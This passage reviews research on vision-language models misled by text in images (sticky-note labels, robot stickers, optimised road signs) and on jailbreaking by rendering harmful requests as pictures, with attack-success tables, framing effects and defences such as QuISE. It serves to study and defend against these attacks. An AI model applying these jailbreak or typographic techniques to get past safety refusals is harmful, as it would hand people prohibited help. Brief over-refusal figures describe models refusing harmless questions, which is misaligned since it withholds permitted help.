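A value of 0.5 means no preference for writing. They searched the last fifth of the encoder's layers and, by default, flagged heads that scored more than one standard deviation above the average for their layer. The search took less than a minute per encoder.

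A vision-language model is better placed than CLIP to tell an object from the writing on it. It usually receives the patch vectors instead of the class token, so the object and the word reach the language model largely in separate tokens. Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, found that LLaVA could to some extent tell the two apart in images that CLIP misclassified.

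Even CLIP's summary vector retains a good deal of information about the object. Cheng and colleagues gave CLIP more detailed descriptions to choose from, such as a cat with the word "dog" written on it and a dog with the word "dog" written on it. Both descriptions mention the written word, so they differ only in the object. Using these descriptions improved accuracy on 500 labelled images by 30% for a smaller version of CLIP and 58% for a larger one.

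### The sticky-note test

The broadest measurement comes from *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,162 photographs that nine people took of objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word on it. The set covers 660 kinds of object and 206 words or short phrases, including some that matter in traffic, such as "pedestrian". Each photograph has one counterpart in which the note is blank and another in which the same word appears in a digital font. The model has to choose between the object and the written word.

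Without the words, nearly every model got nearly every photograph right. Across 99 CLIP-type encoders, handwritten words lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points, and digital words by 36. Accuracy for the version of OpenAI's CLIP encoder that the tested LLaVA models use fell from 99.2% to 33.9%, where guessing would score 50%. It picked the written word about twice as often as the object.

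Westerhoff and colleagues found that among encoders with the same design and training method, accuracy with handwritten words in the picture ranged from 68.4% to 91.8% depending on the training data. One of the weaker encoders, at 71.2%, was trained on image-text pairs that developers had selected because OpenAI's CLIP rated them as good matches, which appears to have passed on CLIP's own weakness. Encoders with smaller patches tended to do worse, possibly because smaller patches preserve letter shapes better, although these encoders also differ in size. Accuracy fell as the note took up more of the picture.

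The same photographs gave these results for models that answer in text:

| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
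| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

All three LLaVA models use the same vision encoder, yet the largest lost 14 points and the other two about 40. The language model must therefore affect how much a label matters. Consistent with this, when Westerhoff and colleagues gave a LLaVA-type model an encoder that better resists labels and kept the language model and training the same, robustness did not clearly improve and overall performance fell. Size alone does not explain the differences, since the 90-billion-parameter Llama model did worse than the largest LLaVA.

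All of these models are old by December 2026 standards. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) ran the test on four somewhat newer ones in *QuISE*. An arbitrary word on a sticky note is almost no problem for the best of them, GPT-4.1-mini, which got 99.1% right with handwritten words. LLaVA-OneVision-8B got 92.9%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B 89.7% and InternVL3.5-8B 78.7%.

The test offers only two answers, one of which is the written word, so choosing that word is an unusually easy mistake to make. The scores do not measure how often a model would name the wrong object if asked what was in the picture without answer choices.

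### Size, opacity and position

Cheng and colleagues varied the look of the label. Each image in their test set, TypoD, has a wrong answer printed on it. The questions test whether a model can identify objects, name their colours, count them, and apply everyday knowledge. Labels in the most effective style they found lowered overall accuracy from 87.3% to 45.2% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 88.0% to 60.9% for InstructBLIP, another early open model.

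To find that style, they tried five font sizes from 3 to 15 pixels, five opacity levels, 23 colours and 16 positions in a four-by-four grid. The table gives the difference in percentage points between the highest and lowest accuracy across font sizes and across positions.

| Question | LLaVA-1.5, size | LLaVA-1.5, position | InstructBLIP, size | InstructBLIP, position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 41 | 24 | 35 | 8 |
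| Colour | 23 | 28 | 29 | 12 |
| Number | 38 | 9 | 29 | 9 |
| Everyday knowledge | 39 | 15 | 31 | 7 |

Text size affected accuracy more than position did in seven of the eight comparisons. But the range of sizes starts with letters only 3 pixels tall, which the models could probably hardly read. At sizes of 9 pixels and up, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on objects varies by less than 8 points across sizes and by 24 across positions. Position then matters more than size for LLaVA-1.5 on every kind of question except counting. For InstructBLIP, size still matters more, because its accuracy on objects fell from 94.8% at 9 pixels to 72.8% at 12.

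Accuracy falls in a similar step as the label becomes more opaque. LLaVA-1.5 named 97.6% of objects correctly when the label was at 20% opacity, 86.8% at 40% and 50.8% at 60%. Accuracy barely changed between 80% and full opacity. Letter colour mattered less, with accuracy on objects ranging from 37.8% for yellow to 58.8% for dark orange.

For LLaVA-1.5, the horizontal position of a label had more effect than the vertical one. Accuracy on objects averaged about 45% when the label was in one of the two middle columns and about 60% when it was in an outer column. On colour questions, accuracy was 89.5% without a label, at least 80% with a label in an outer column, and 56.9% with one in the bottom row and third column. Photographs tend to have their subject near the middle, so a central label may also have covered part of the object. InstructBLIP showed no such pattern. Its differences between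 positions were small enough that some could be due to chance, especially on colours, where the test had only 190 questions.

### Which words mislead

Lu and colleagues found that changing the meaning of misleading words in an image restored more accuracy than changing their appearance. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-8B on 600 images. The two models averaged 88.9% accuracy on the original images and 57.1% when the images contained misleading words. Blurring, fading, rotating or shrinking the words, or changing their font, raised accuracy only to 64.6%. Replacing the words with a vague one such as "object" or with gibberish, or removing them, raised it to 86.6%.

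A second experiment varied whether the replacement words were relevant to the question and whether they matched the picture. If the question is about the colour of a cloth, for example, the name of a wrong colour is relevant but does not match. Relevant words that did not match the picture hurt performance by 10 to 12 points more than relevant words that did. Irrelevant words made little difference either way.

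A model can do well on images with misleading sticky notes and badly on images with other misleading text. Lu and colleagues also tested models on images with misleading text that a vision-language model had supplied to suit each picture. GPT-4.1-mini, which was nearly perfect on the sticky notes, answered 54.8% of these questions correctly, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 17.1% correctly. Some of the questions may be difficult even without the text, but replacing the words raised the Qwen model's accuracy to 63.7%, so the words caused a large share of its errors.

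Wang and colleagues studied the same effect across sets of images. They assumed that a person or program inspecting a service's incoming pictures would notice the same word on many of them, so they allowed each word only once per set. The classifier still saw one picture at a time. Each set contained 579 images that a CLIP model normally classified correctly and 579 one-word labels to distribute among them.

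Matching each word to a picture with a similar CLIP vector raised the misclassification rate by 21% over random assignment. Some matches, such as "ballplayer" on a picture of a baseball, make sense to a person. Others, such as "sidewinder" (a kind of snake) on a pizza, reflect quirks of CLIP's vectors. Misclassification increased as the rules allowed more repetition.

The matched words also misled InstructBLIP, although Wang and colleagues had used only CLIP to choose them. They lowered its accuracy from 63% to 39%, while random words lowered it from 62% to 49%. The model had to choose between the true class and the written one, so even without words on the images, its accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

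A model has to read a word to be misled by its meaning, but reading ability is a poor predictor of how often this happens. *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* (2025) found that smaller models could transcribe inserted text reliably but were less affected by it than larger ones. With the sticky notes, by contrast, larger models were usually more resistant.

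Such results can easily mislead, as a test on fonts shows. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) asked models to identify one of 15 fonts when the text spelled the name of a different font. Every Qwen model fell to 6.7%, the rate expected from guessing. The paper concludes that the meaning of the text fully overrode its appearance, but a model that always gave the written name would score zero. Chance accuracy could equally mean that the models cannot recognise fonts, and the Qwen3 models scored only about 10% on this benchmark.

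### Two texts in the same place

Text can also compete with other text. For *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026), İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues made 300 images, each with two phrases of equal length in the same space. Thin, sharp outlines form one phrase, and soft shading forms the other. They showed the images to ten people and six models: GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5.

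| Share of phrases read without error | Outlined, 512 × 512 pixels | Shaded, 512 × 512 pixels | Outlined, 64 × 64 pixels | Shaded, 64 × 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.7% | 96.3% | 0% | 98.7% |
| Models | 80.3–99.7% | 0–1.0% | 0% | 93.7–100% |

At the larger size, people could read both phrases, but the models read only the outlined one. Telling the models that there were two phrases and how to look for the second did not help. The Gemini models then usually returned two phrases, but the second was almost always wrong and often unrelated to the image. At the smaller size, the outlines disappeared and the models read the shaded phrase easily.

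The models can therefore read soft shading, but not when sharp lines lie on top of it. Resizing can replace one message with another, much as in the resizing attacks described earlier. İncidelen and colleagues suggest that stamps and watermarks on documents could cause similar trouble, but they tested only one style of lettering, so it is unclear how far the result extends to such marks.

### Labels in physical scenes

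A camera on a robot or vehicle sees a label from changing angles and distances, and often only in part. Two attack studies, SceneTAP and CHAI, chose the wording of signs together with their appearance in the scene. SceneTAP used a language model to plan text that would look natural in its surroundings, and Iranmanesh and Liu report that it misled leading models in physical settings too. On SceneTAP images, Lu and colleagues measured accuracies of 86.8% for GPT-4.1-mini, 72.3% for LLaVA-OneVision-8B, 71.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 59.3% for InternVL3.5-8B. All four models were less accurate than on images with sticky notes, but the questions differ between the two sets, so placement may account for only part of the gap.

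The CHAI attack targeted drones and ground vehicles steered by a vision-language model. According to Iranmanesh and Liu, it succeeded in more than 87% of trials with real robotic vehicles and in up to 95.5% of drone object-tracking trials. CHAI optimised the colour, font and position of its signs, so these rates show what a determined adversary can achieve and are weak evidence of how ordinary signs affect such vehicles.

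Iranmanesh and Liu tested a simulated household robot that had to find an object, pick it up and carry it to a given place. They put an unoptimised printed sticker with the object's name where the robot would probably see it before the object itself. In 40 of 59 runs (67.8%), the robot picked up something else.

This result is less alarming than the percentage alone makes it seem. In 37 of the 40 cases, the wrong object was the sticker itself, and the simulator let the robot pick it up without modelling physical contact. The robot's original object detector does not respond to written labels, so Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP to choose the target, imitating other robots that rely on CLIP-like encoders. They also had few usable runs. Even without a sticker, the robot completed the task in only 10 of 1,199 attempts and failed only at the last step in another 49.

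In the other three cases, a knife partly hid the sticker. The system cropped the image around the knife, and the crop it passed to CLIP included the writing behind it. The robot picked up the knife. A label can thus change how CLIP identifies a neighbouring object if both fall within the same crop.

In the 19 runs where the sticker had no effect, CLIP's score for it never reached the threshold for recognising the target. Iranmanesh and Liu attribute this to the viewing angle, to objects in the way and to crops that cut off the text. But a single view in which the sticker passed the threshold was enough to mislead the robot, because it stored each recognised object in a map of the room and did not check again before grasping. In some runs, it wandered for several seconds and then came back for the sticker. Iranmanesh and Liu propose that the system require agreement between several views before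 storing an object, and check the object again before the robot grasps it.

Text in a scene can also do harm without changing the model's answer. Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, found that some printed text made models reason longer, which multiplied response times by up to 4.74.

### Defences, and the need to read

Once researchers know which heads carry writing to CLIP's class token, they can switch them off. Dyslexify selects heads to switch off in order of their attention to text. It skips any head whose removal does not help with labelled images, and it stops before accuracy on ordinary images falls by one percentage point. It never selected more than 10.1% of an encoder's heads. Accuracy on labelled images from the 100-class set rose by up to 22.06 points, and accuracy on the unlabelled originals fell by less than one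 point.

Liu and colleagues used their attribution scores to choose the heads and compared their method, concept localization, with Dyslexify on five CLIP encoders. On RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs with written labels, average accuracy was 55.1% without a defence, 67.0% with Dyslexify and 71.7% with concept localization. Both methods used the same small sample of training images. With its full training set, Dyslexify reached 68.5%. On images without written labels, the two methods were about equal, at 81.3% for Dyslexify and 81.0% for concept localization.

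Both methods need access to the encoder's internals. QuISE, the defence that Lu and colleagues propose, does not, so it can protect commercial models. It asks the model which words in the image might influence the answer. It then makes two edited copies of the image, each with different words unrelated to the question or the picture, and asks the question again for each copy. If the two answers agree, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise, it keeps the model's answer for the original image.

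| Model | Accuracy with misleading text | Accuracy with QuISE | Errors caused by the text that QuISE corrected | Right answers that QuISE spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.8% | 78.0% | 73.9% | 0.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 43.8% | 73.3% | 75.0% | 0.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33.2% | 63.4% | 70.3% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 85.8% | 67.9% | 0.8% |

More than half of these images come from the set with text tailored to each picture, which lowers the starting accuracy. A simpler defence, asking the model to look for suspicious text before it answers, corrected only 19% to 29% of the errors and made 2% to 13% of the right answers wrong. Prompting had worked better in earlier results from TypoD. Asking LLaVA-1.5 for a detailed description before its answer reduced the loss caused by labels from about 42 points to 18, and also telling it to ignore written text reduced the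 loss to 14.

The obvious objection to all of these defences is that a model often needs to read the text in an image, as Chang and colleagues' road signs illustrate. Hufe and colleagues accept this and recommend their altered encoders for uses where the danger from misleading text outweighs the value of reading it. They tried one in a model for diagnosing skin lesions, which presumably doesn't need to read text.

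QuISE is designed to avoid the choice by using a second copy. If a user asks what a sign says, two copies with different words should produce different answers, in which case QuISE keeps the original answer. This only partly preserves the models' ability to read. When Lu and colleagues tested 1,000 questions about text in ordinary images, with no misleading words, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 80.5% of its normal score with QuISE, compared with about 40% when the defence used a single edited copy. The low rates of spoiled answers in the table therefore understate how much performance drops for anyone who mainly needs text read aloud. Erasing the selected words instead of replacing them worked slightly better against misleading text, but it preserved 37 to 42 percentage points less of the models' reading performance.

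This difficulty isn't limited to one method, because the words that mislead a model most are those relevant to the question, which are also the words it most needs when they are true. A fair test therefore has to include both images whose text the model should ignore and images on which a defence should leave its performance unchanged. RIO-Bench, a large set of questions about images, includes both. In one part, the images contain misleading text, and the model has to answer from the visible objects. Another part uses clean images to show how a defence affects the model when no text is misleading.

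Liu and colleagues tested concept localization, with both parts, on seven vision-language models. On images with misleading text, it improved accuracy by 1.0 to 1.6 points for three Qwen3-VL models, by 1.5 to 1.7 for two Gemma 3 models and by almost nothing for two InternVL3.5 models. Accuracy on clean images changed by between −0.3% and +0.6%. The gains on CLIP had been more than ten times as large. These models pass all their patch tokens to the language model, so the text can still reach it by many other routes when a few heads in the encoder are silenced.

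## Whether putting a request into a picture weakens refusal

Someone who expects a model to refuse a typed question can instead send the question as a picture of text, with a harmless typed line asking the model to respond to it. In 2023 this worked well on several open models. Later results are mixed, partly because researchers have used the same name for different comparisons.

### FigStep

The early evidence comes from *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared in 2023. It tested six open models of that time on 500 harmful questions across ten topics. Each model received every question both as typed text and as a reworded request in a picture. People checked the replies and counted an attack as successful if any of five attempts produced a prohibited reply. The average success rate was 44.8% for typed questions and 82.5% for requests in pictures.

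| Model | Typed question | Rendered request |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 57.4% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 45.4% | 88.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2 7B | 23.8% | 82.6% |
| MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna 7B | 50.6% | 68.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna 13B | 83.4% | 85.2% |
| CogVLM | 8.2% | 87.0% |

Including CogVLM exaggerates the effect. When CogVLM received a typed question without a picture, it replied that the image contained no information, which is neither an answer nor a refusal. Without CogVLM, the averages are 52.1% and 81.6%, and the gap shrinks from 38 points to 29.

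When the request moved from typed text to an image, its wording changed too. Gong and colleagues separated the two changes in a smaller test with 50 questions and three of the models.

| What the model received | LLaVA-1.5 13B | MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2 | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question, typed | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| Original question, in a picture | 0% | 26% | 4% |
| Reworded request, typed | 60% | 30% | 0% |
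| Reworded request, in a picture | 92% | 90% | 82% |

Putting the original question into a picture made two of the three models less likely to answer it, but doing the same with the reworded request made all three much more likely to answer. So even in the result that made rendered requests famous, the picture weakened refusal only when combined with a particular wording.

The effect was smaller on the commercial models of the time. Success rose from 18% to 34% on GPT-4V and from 28% to 48% on GPT-4o.

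### Aligned in meaning but not in safety

Gong and colleagues attribute their result to these language models having learned to refuse from text before developers attached a vision encoder. Later training on images taught the system to turn a picture of the word "poison" into tokens that the language model could read as that word, but did not require those tokens to trigger a refusal, as the typed word might. Gong and colleagues describe the visual tokens as aligned with text in meaning but not in safety.

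The evidence comes from the vectors that the language model's last layer produced for harmless and prohibited questions on three topics. These were plotted in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar vectors close together. In MiniGPT-4, typed questions formed two separate groups, one harmless and one prohibited, while the groups for questions rendered as images overlapped. This is suggestive, but t-SNE distorts distances when it reduces thousands of dimensions to two, so groups that overlap on the plot may still be easy to tell apart in the original vectors.

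The explanation fits newer models less well. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, from August 2026, tested ten open models by pairing harmful images with a neutral typed question that asked for the steps of whatever activity the image showed. The models refused between 10.4% and 93.4% of the time when the image showed a harmful scene and between 61.7% and 100% of the time when it contained harmful writing. Every model refused the writing more often.

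To look for the cause inside the models, the paper also replaced the activity of individual neurons with their average activity on harmless requests and checked whether refusal became less likely. This identified 48 to 130 neurons per model, less than 0.01% of the total, that drive the refusal of typed requests. Suppressing them together lowered refusal of typed requests by 9 to 33 percentage points. It was also the only intervention that consistently and substantially lowered refusal across all the image conditions, which included pictures of text. This is probably because the models read the words in a picture, and reading them activates the refusal mechanism they learned from text.

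Refusal does not fully transfer from typed requests to requests rendered as images. On average, the ten models refused 92.6% of direct typed requests and 87.5% of rendered ones with the neutral question. The largest drop was 17.5 points, for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. Some of the difference may come from the question, since the wording differed between the two conditions.

The mechanism can also make models refuse harmless requests. The models refused safe questions at most 6.1% of the time without an image, but between 10.6% and 59.9% of the time when the question came with an unrelated picture of harmful text.

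### Typed text against twelve font sizes

*Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, April 2026) reports a more detailed comparison. The researchers sent each of 1,000 harmful prompts from SALAD-Bench, a public collection, to four models, both as plain text and as a picture. The pictures were 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, with black letters on a white background in twelve font sizes from 6 to 28 pixels, and came with a neutral typed instruction. The researchers turned off the provider's separate filters for the three commercial models. GPT-4o judged the replies and counted a reply as a success if it contained any useful information, even alongside warnings.

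| Attack success rate | Plain text | Picture, 6 px | Picture, 8 px | Picture, 10 px | Picture, best size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 0.3% | 3.5% | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 1.2% | 10.5% | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 85.0% | 15.0% | 67.9% | 73.5% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9% | 23.9% | 40.8% | 43.1% | 48.2% |

These results are roughly the opposite of FigStep's. GPT-4o answered the typed prompts almost five times as often as the rendered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about twice as often. Mistral-Large-3 was somewhat more likely to answer typed prompts, and Qwen3-VL-4B answered both kinds about equally often. The last column is biased slightly towards pictures, because it uses the most successful of twelve sizes.

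Success rose steeply between font sizes of 6 and 10 pixels and then levelled off, probably because the models could not read the smallest text reliably. Capitals in a typical sans-serif font are about 0.7 times the font size, so the threshold corresponds to capitals roughly 6 to 7 pixels tall. Vohra and Xu found a similar limit for newer models, which could all read letters 6 pixels tall or smaller on a background of the same width.

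A low success rate at 6 pixels is therefore weak evidence of safety. Cisco, where the three researchers work, later examined 50 prompts that GPT-4o and Claude answered when they were given as text but not when they were given as degraded pictures. At 6 pixels, GPT-4o failed to read the text in 35 cases and refused in only 10.

Differences among the sizes above 10 pixels probably mean little. Qwen3-VL-4B's success rate on the unaltered 20-pixel pictures was 48.2% in one experiment and 43.4% in another. No two sizes above 10 pixels differ by much more than those 4.8 percentage points for any of the models.

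The second experiment compared the 20-pixel originals with nine altered versions. Noise, moderate blur, lower contrast, inverted colours and a grey background each changed success by about 5 points or less. Rotation and heavier damage had larger effects.

| Change to the picture | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 43.4% |
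| Rotated 30° | 6.1% | 8.3% | 37.7% | 24.9% |
| Rotated 90° | 4.8% | 9.2% | 39.9% | 18.2% |
| Heavy blur | 2.7% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 25.2% |
| Blur, noise and low contrast | 3.0% | 3.2% | 44.6% | 28.7% |

Balakrishnan and colleagues describe Claude as relatively stable under rotation, but its success rate fell by about half, as Mistral's did. GPT-4o's rate hardly changed, though at 6% it had little room to fall. Rotation appears to affect more than a model's ability to read the text. In Cisco's 50 cases, GPT-4o refused 28 of the pictures rotated by 90 degrees and could not read 12.

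### Why typed text did better

The prompts help explain why typed text worked so well. All of them were existing jailbreaks, texts written or computed to get past a model's refusals, usually in typed form. About 23% came from a method that searches by computer for effective strings of characters. GPT-4o answered 76.4% of these when they were typed and 4.9% when they were rendered as images. Such strings probably depend on their exact text tokens, and a picture of the same characters produces different tokens.

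These computed strings account for about half of GPT-4o's successes on typed text. Without them, the gap would narrow, but typed prompts would still succeed more often than rendered ones, at about 23% against 8% for GPT-4o and 43% against 20% for Claude. The remaining prompts are also jailbreaks, so the experiment mainly measures how well text jailbreaks work when turned into pictures, not whether a picture makes an ordinary harmful request more effective.

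MM-SafetyBench, a widely used benchmark from 2024, is closer to that case. It has 13 categories of harmful scenario and four conditions: text only, text with a generated picture, text with a picture of the key phrase, and text with both. In the picture conditions, most of the request is usually still typed. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) added a condition in which the whole instruction is in the picture. This raised the attack success rate by an average of 3.74 points for a Qwen model, 7.93 for an InternVL model and 9.30 for a LLaVA model. On average, the rate was higher than in each of the four original conditions, including text only.

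The gap is somewhat larger for LLaVA-CoT, an open reasoning model. In *Safe in Its Own Words*, it complied with 55.6% of harmful instructions from FigStep when they were typed and 70.1% when they were in an image. However, the typed condition had no image, and the model does not use its multimodal reasoning mode without one. Zhang and colleagues found that even a blank image can change how often a model refuses, so a comparison between text alone and a picture of text changes both whether an image is present and where the request appears.

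### What embedding distance can explain

Balakrishnan and colleagues also looked for a way to predict which pictures would succeed. They used two embedding models, JinaCLIP and Qwen3-VL-Embedding, which convert both text and images into vectors that can be compared directly. If a is the vector for the picture and b is the vector for the same prompt as text, the distance between them is

d = ‖ a / ‖a‖ − b / ‖b‖ ‖

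Dividing each vector by its length leaves only its direction, so the distance depends only on the angle θ between them:

d² = 2 − 2 cos θ

A smaller distance therefore means a higher cosine similarity, the measure CLIP uses to match images with captions. With JinaCLIP, enlarging the letters from 6 to 28 pixels made the picture more similar to its own text. The average distance fell from 1.265 to 1.090, which corresponds to a rise in cosine similarity from about 0.20 to 0.41.

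Across the twelve sizes, attack success tended to be higher when the embeddings of the picture and its text were closer together. The correlations between distance and success were between −0.71 and −0.80 for JinaCLIP and between −0.81 and −0.93 for Qwen3-VL-Embedding. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest that success depends on how closely the two embeddings match, and that the distance could help estimate risk without querying the target model.

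The correlation between embedding distance and success could arise even if distance had no effect on refusal, because legibility probably affects both. When the letters are too small to read, the embedding model cannot match the picture with its text, and the target model cannot follow the request.

Twelve sizes also provide only twelve points, and the two smallest sizes account for most of the pattern. Calculating the JinaCLIP correlations again from the published averages, without 6 and 8 pixels, gives a very different result:

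| Correlation between distance and success | All twelve sizes | The ten sizes from 10 px |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.80 | +0.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.73 | +0.80 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | −0.71 | −0.13 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | −0.80 | −0.57 |

Once the text is legible, only Qwen3-VL-4B still shows a clear relationship in the expected direction. The relationship reverses for Claude, although a single high value at 10 pixels strongly affects that figure. With Qwen3-VL-Embedding, the correlations computed over the ten sizes range from −0.59 to +0.46.

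Distance is also a poor predictor of which kind of prompt will succeed. On average, the computed strings were closer to their pictures than prompts from TAP, another automated jailbreak method, were to theirs. Yet GPT-4o answered 4.9% of the rendered strings and 38.4% of the rendered TAP prompts.

Blurring or rotating the pictures also raised the distance and lowered success, which gives some independent support. But those changes also make text harder to read. To isolate the effect of distance, an experiment would have to change it while keeping legibility constant.

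### Requests that a picture conceals

Most of the tests so far use requests stated in plain words. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026; presented at ICML) tests requests that neither the picture nor the typed text states openly, so the model has to work out the intent. Each visual method has a text-only control that conceals the request in a similar way.

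The most striking result was for Claude Haiku 4.5. With five attempts per request, one visual method succeeded at least once on 40.9% of requests, compared with 10.7% for its control. With one attempt, the rates were 15.1% and 4.4%. Three judge models voted on each reply, and only clear, usable help counted as success.

| Model | Text, one attempt | Visual, one attempt | Text, five attempts | Visual, five attempts |
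|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.4% | 15.1% | 10.7% | 40.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.9% | 3.8% | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.5% | 8.2% | 15.1% | 14.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.8% | 90.6% | 89.3% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 58.5% | 62.3% | 84.9% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.4% | 62.9% | 86.8% | 86.2% |

No other model shows a comparable gap with five attempts. Another method in the same paper reversed the result for Claude Haiku 4.5, succeeding 13.8% of the time in visual form and 39.6% in text. Azulay and colleagues attribute the reversal to ambiguity, since models misunderstood the visual version more often. Across all their methods and models, the visual version did better than its control in 11 of 23 comparisons. The results support their point that safety training on text can fail to cover intent conveyed visually, but they do not show that the visual form is generally more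 effective.

The April results and the Claude Haiku result can both be true because an attack has to clear two obstacles. The model must understand the request, and it must then not refuse. If U is the share of requests it understands and R is the share of those it refuses, the attack success rate is approximately

A = U × (1 − R)

Suppose a model understands every typed request and refuses 80% of them, so it answers 20%. When the same requests are put into pictures, it understands only half of them and refuses 60% of those, so it again answers 20% of the total. The success rate is unchanged, even though the model is less likely to refuse the requests it understands. If it understood every picture and still refused 60%, it would answer 40%.

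A picture can move U and R in different directions, depending on what it contains. In the April experiment, legible pictures showed the request openly, so a model that read them could recognise it and refuse. Turning a jailbreak into a picture could also remove whatever made it effective as text. In the ICML experiment, both versions concealed the request, although individual harmful words could still be visible. The outcome depended on whether a model could work out the request from each form and whether it then recognised the harm.

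The two papers' experiments also used different Claude models, judges and numbers of attempts, so even their single-attempt figures are not directly comparable.

### The carrier and the framing

The comparisons so far often vary the carrier together with the framing, meaning how the request is worded and presented. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied them separately in *MMJailBench*. They combined 272 harmful aims with six framings, such as a story, an academic analysis or a piece of code. Each request came with one of five kinds of relevant picture and was either typed or rendered in an image. They tested 16 models, each on 272 × 6 × 5 × 2 = 16,320 inputs. Because the typed requests also came with pictures, the carrier comparison does not depend on whether an image is present.

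Across all models, typed requests succeeded 50.70% of the time and rendered ones 40.59%. To find out how much of this came from misreading, Wang and colleagues also calculated success only among inputs that the model had understood:

success given understanding = successes / (inputs − misunderstood inputs)

The models misunderstood 0.37% of typed requests and 4.14% of requests rendered as images. With those cases removed, typed requests succeeded 50.89% of the time and rendered ones 42.34%, so misreading accounts for only about 15% of the original gap. Typed requests succeeded more often in all 18 subcategories of harm, by 6 to 12 percentage points.

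Framing mattered more than the carrier. Averaged over the 16 models, the most effective framing succeeded 64% of the time and the least effective 23%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, success ranged from 0.7% to 91.4% depending on the framing, while changing the carrier shifted it by 0.8 points. A difference this large is unlikely to come only from comparing six framings with two carriers, although more options do tend to produce a wider range.

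The carrier still had a large effect on a few models. It changed success by 50.5 points for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, 34.6 for Kimi K2.5 and 34.3 for Gemini 3 Flash. The published table gives the size of each change but not its direction. On average, though, success was about 10 points lower for rendered requests. Given the sizes of the individual changes, the increases can total only about 25 points, so the three largest changes must be drops. By the same calculation, rendering must have raised success for at least one other model.

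The content of the picture can also frame the request. Without a picture, the average success rate was 34.77%. With pictures relevant to the request, it rose to between 43.22% and 47.73%, and it was highest with an image of an authorisation document. An irrelevant nature photograph raised it by only 0.72 percentage points. Visual signs of legitimacy apparently made the models more likely to help, even though anyone can make such a picture.

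In the April tests, typed prompts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 about twice as often as prompts rendered as images. In MMJailBench, the success rates for the two carriers differed by only 0.8 points, and the overall rate against the model was 8.96%. The results most likely differ because of the prompts, since MMJailBench uses six fixed framings and none of the computed strings. The judges also counted any useful information as a success in April, while in MMJailBench a reply had to give actionable help.

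### Where recent models stand

The original FigStep attack has become much less effective on some models, but not all. Azulay and colleagues tested six models released in 2025 and 2026 with this attack and with the MM-SafetyBench condition that puts only the key phrase in a picture. The table gives success rates for a single attempt.

| Model | FigStep | Key phrase in a picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.0% | 3.8% |
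| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 11.3% | 32.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 37.0% | 24.5% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 answered a third of the FigStep requests but 5% of the others, while Qwen3-VL-32B answered a smaller share of the FigStep requests than of the others. A model's result on one kind of rendered request can therefore be a poor predictor of its result on another.

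In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (January 2026) ran all 5,040 MM-SafetyBench inputs on five models. GPT-5.2 replied safely to 94.84% of them, Gemini 3 Pro to 90.38%, Qwen3-VL to 89.94%, Grok 4.1 Fast to 85.32% and Doubao 1.8 to 78.75%. A reply counts as safe if it is harmless for any reason, including because the model misunderstood the picture. The test has no text-only control, so it cannot show whether the pictures made these models more or less likely to refuse.

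Ma and colleagues also ran one set of attacks using text and another using images with text, and all five models had higher safe rates against the second. GPT-5.2's safe rate was 54.26% against the text attacks and 97.24% against the image-and-text attacks. The two sets contain different attacks, and the text set may be stronger, so the difference doesn't show that pictures make GPT-5.2 safer.

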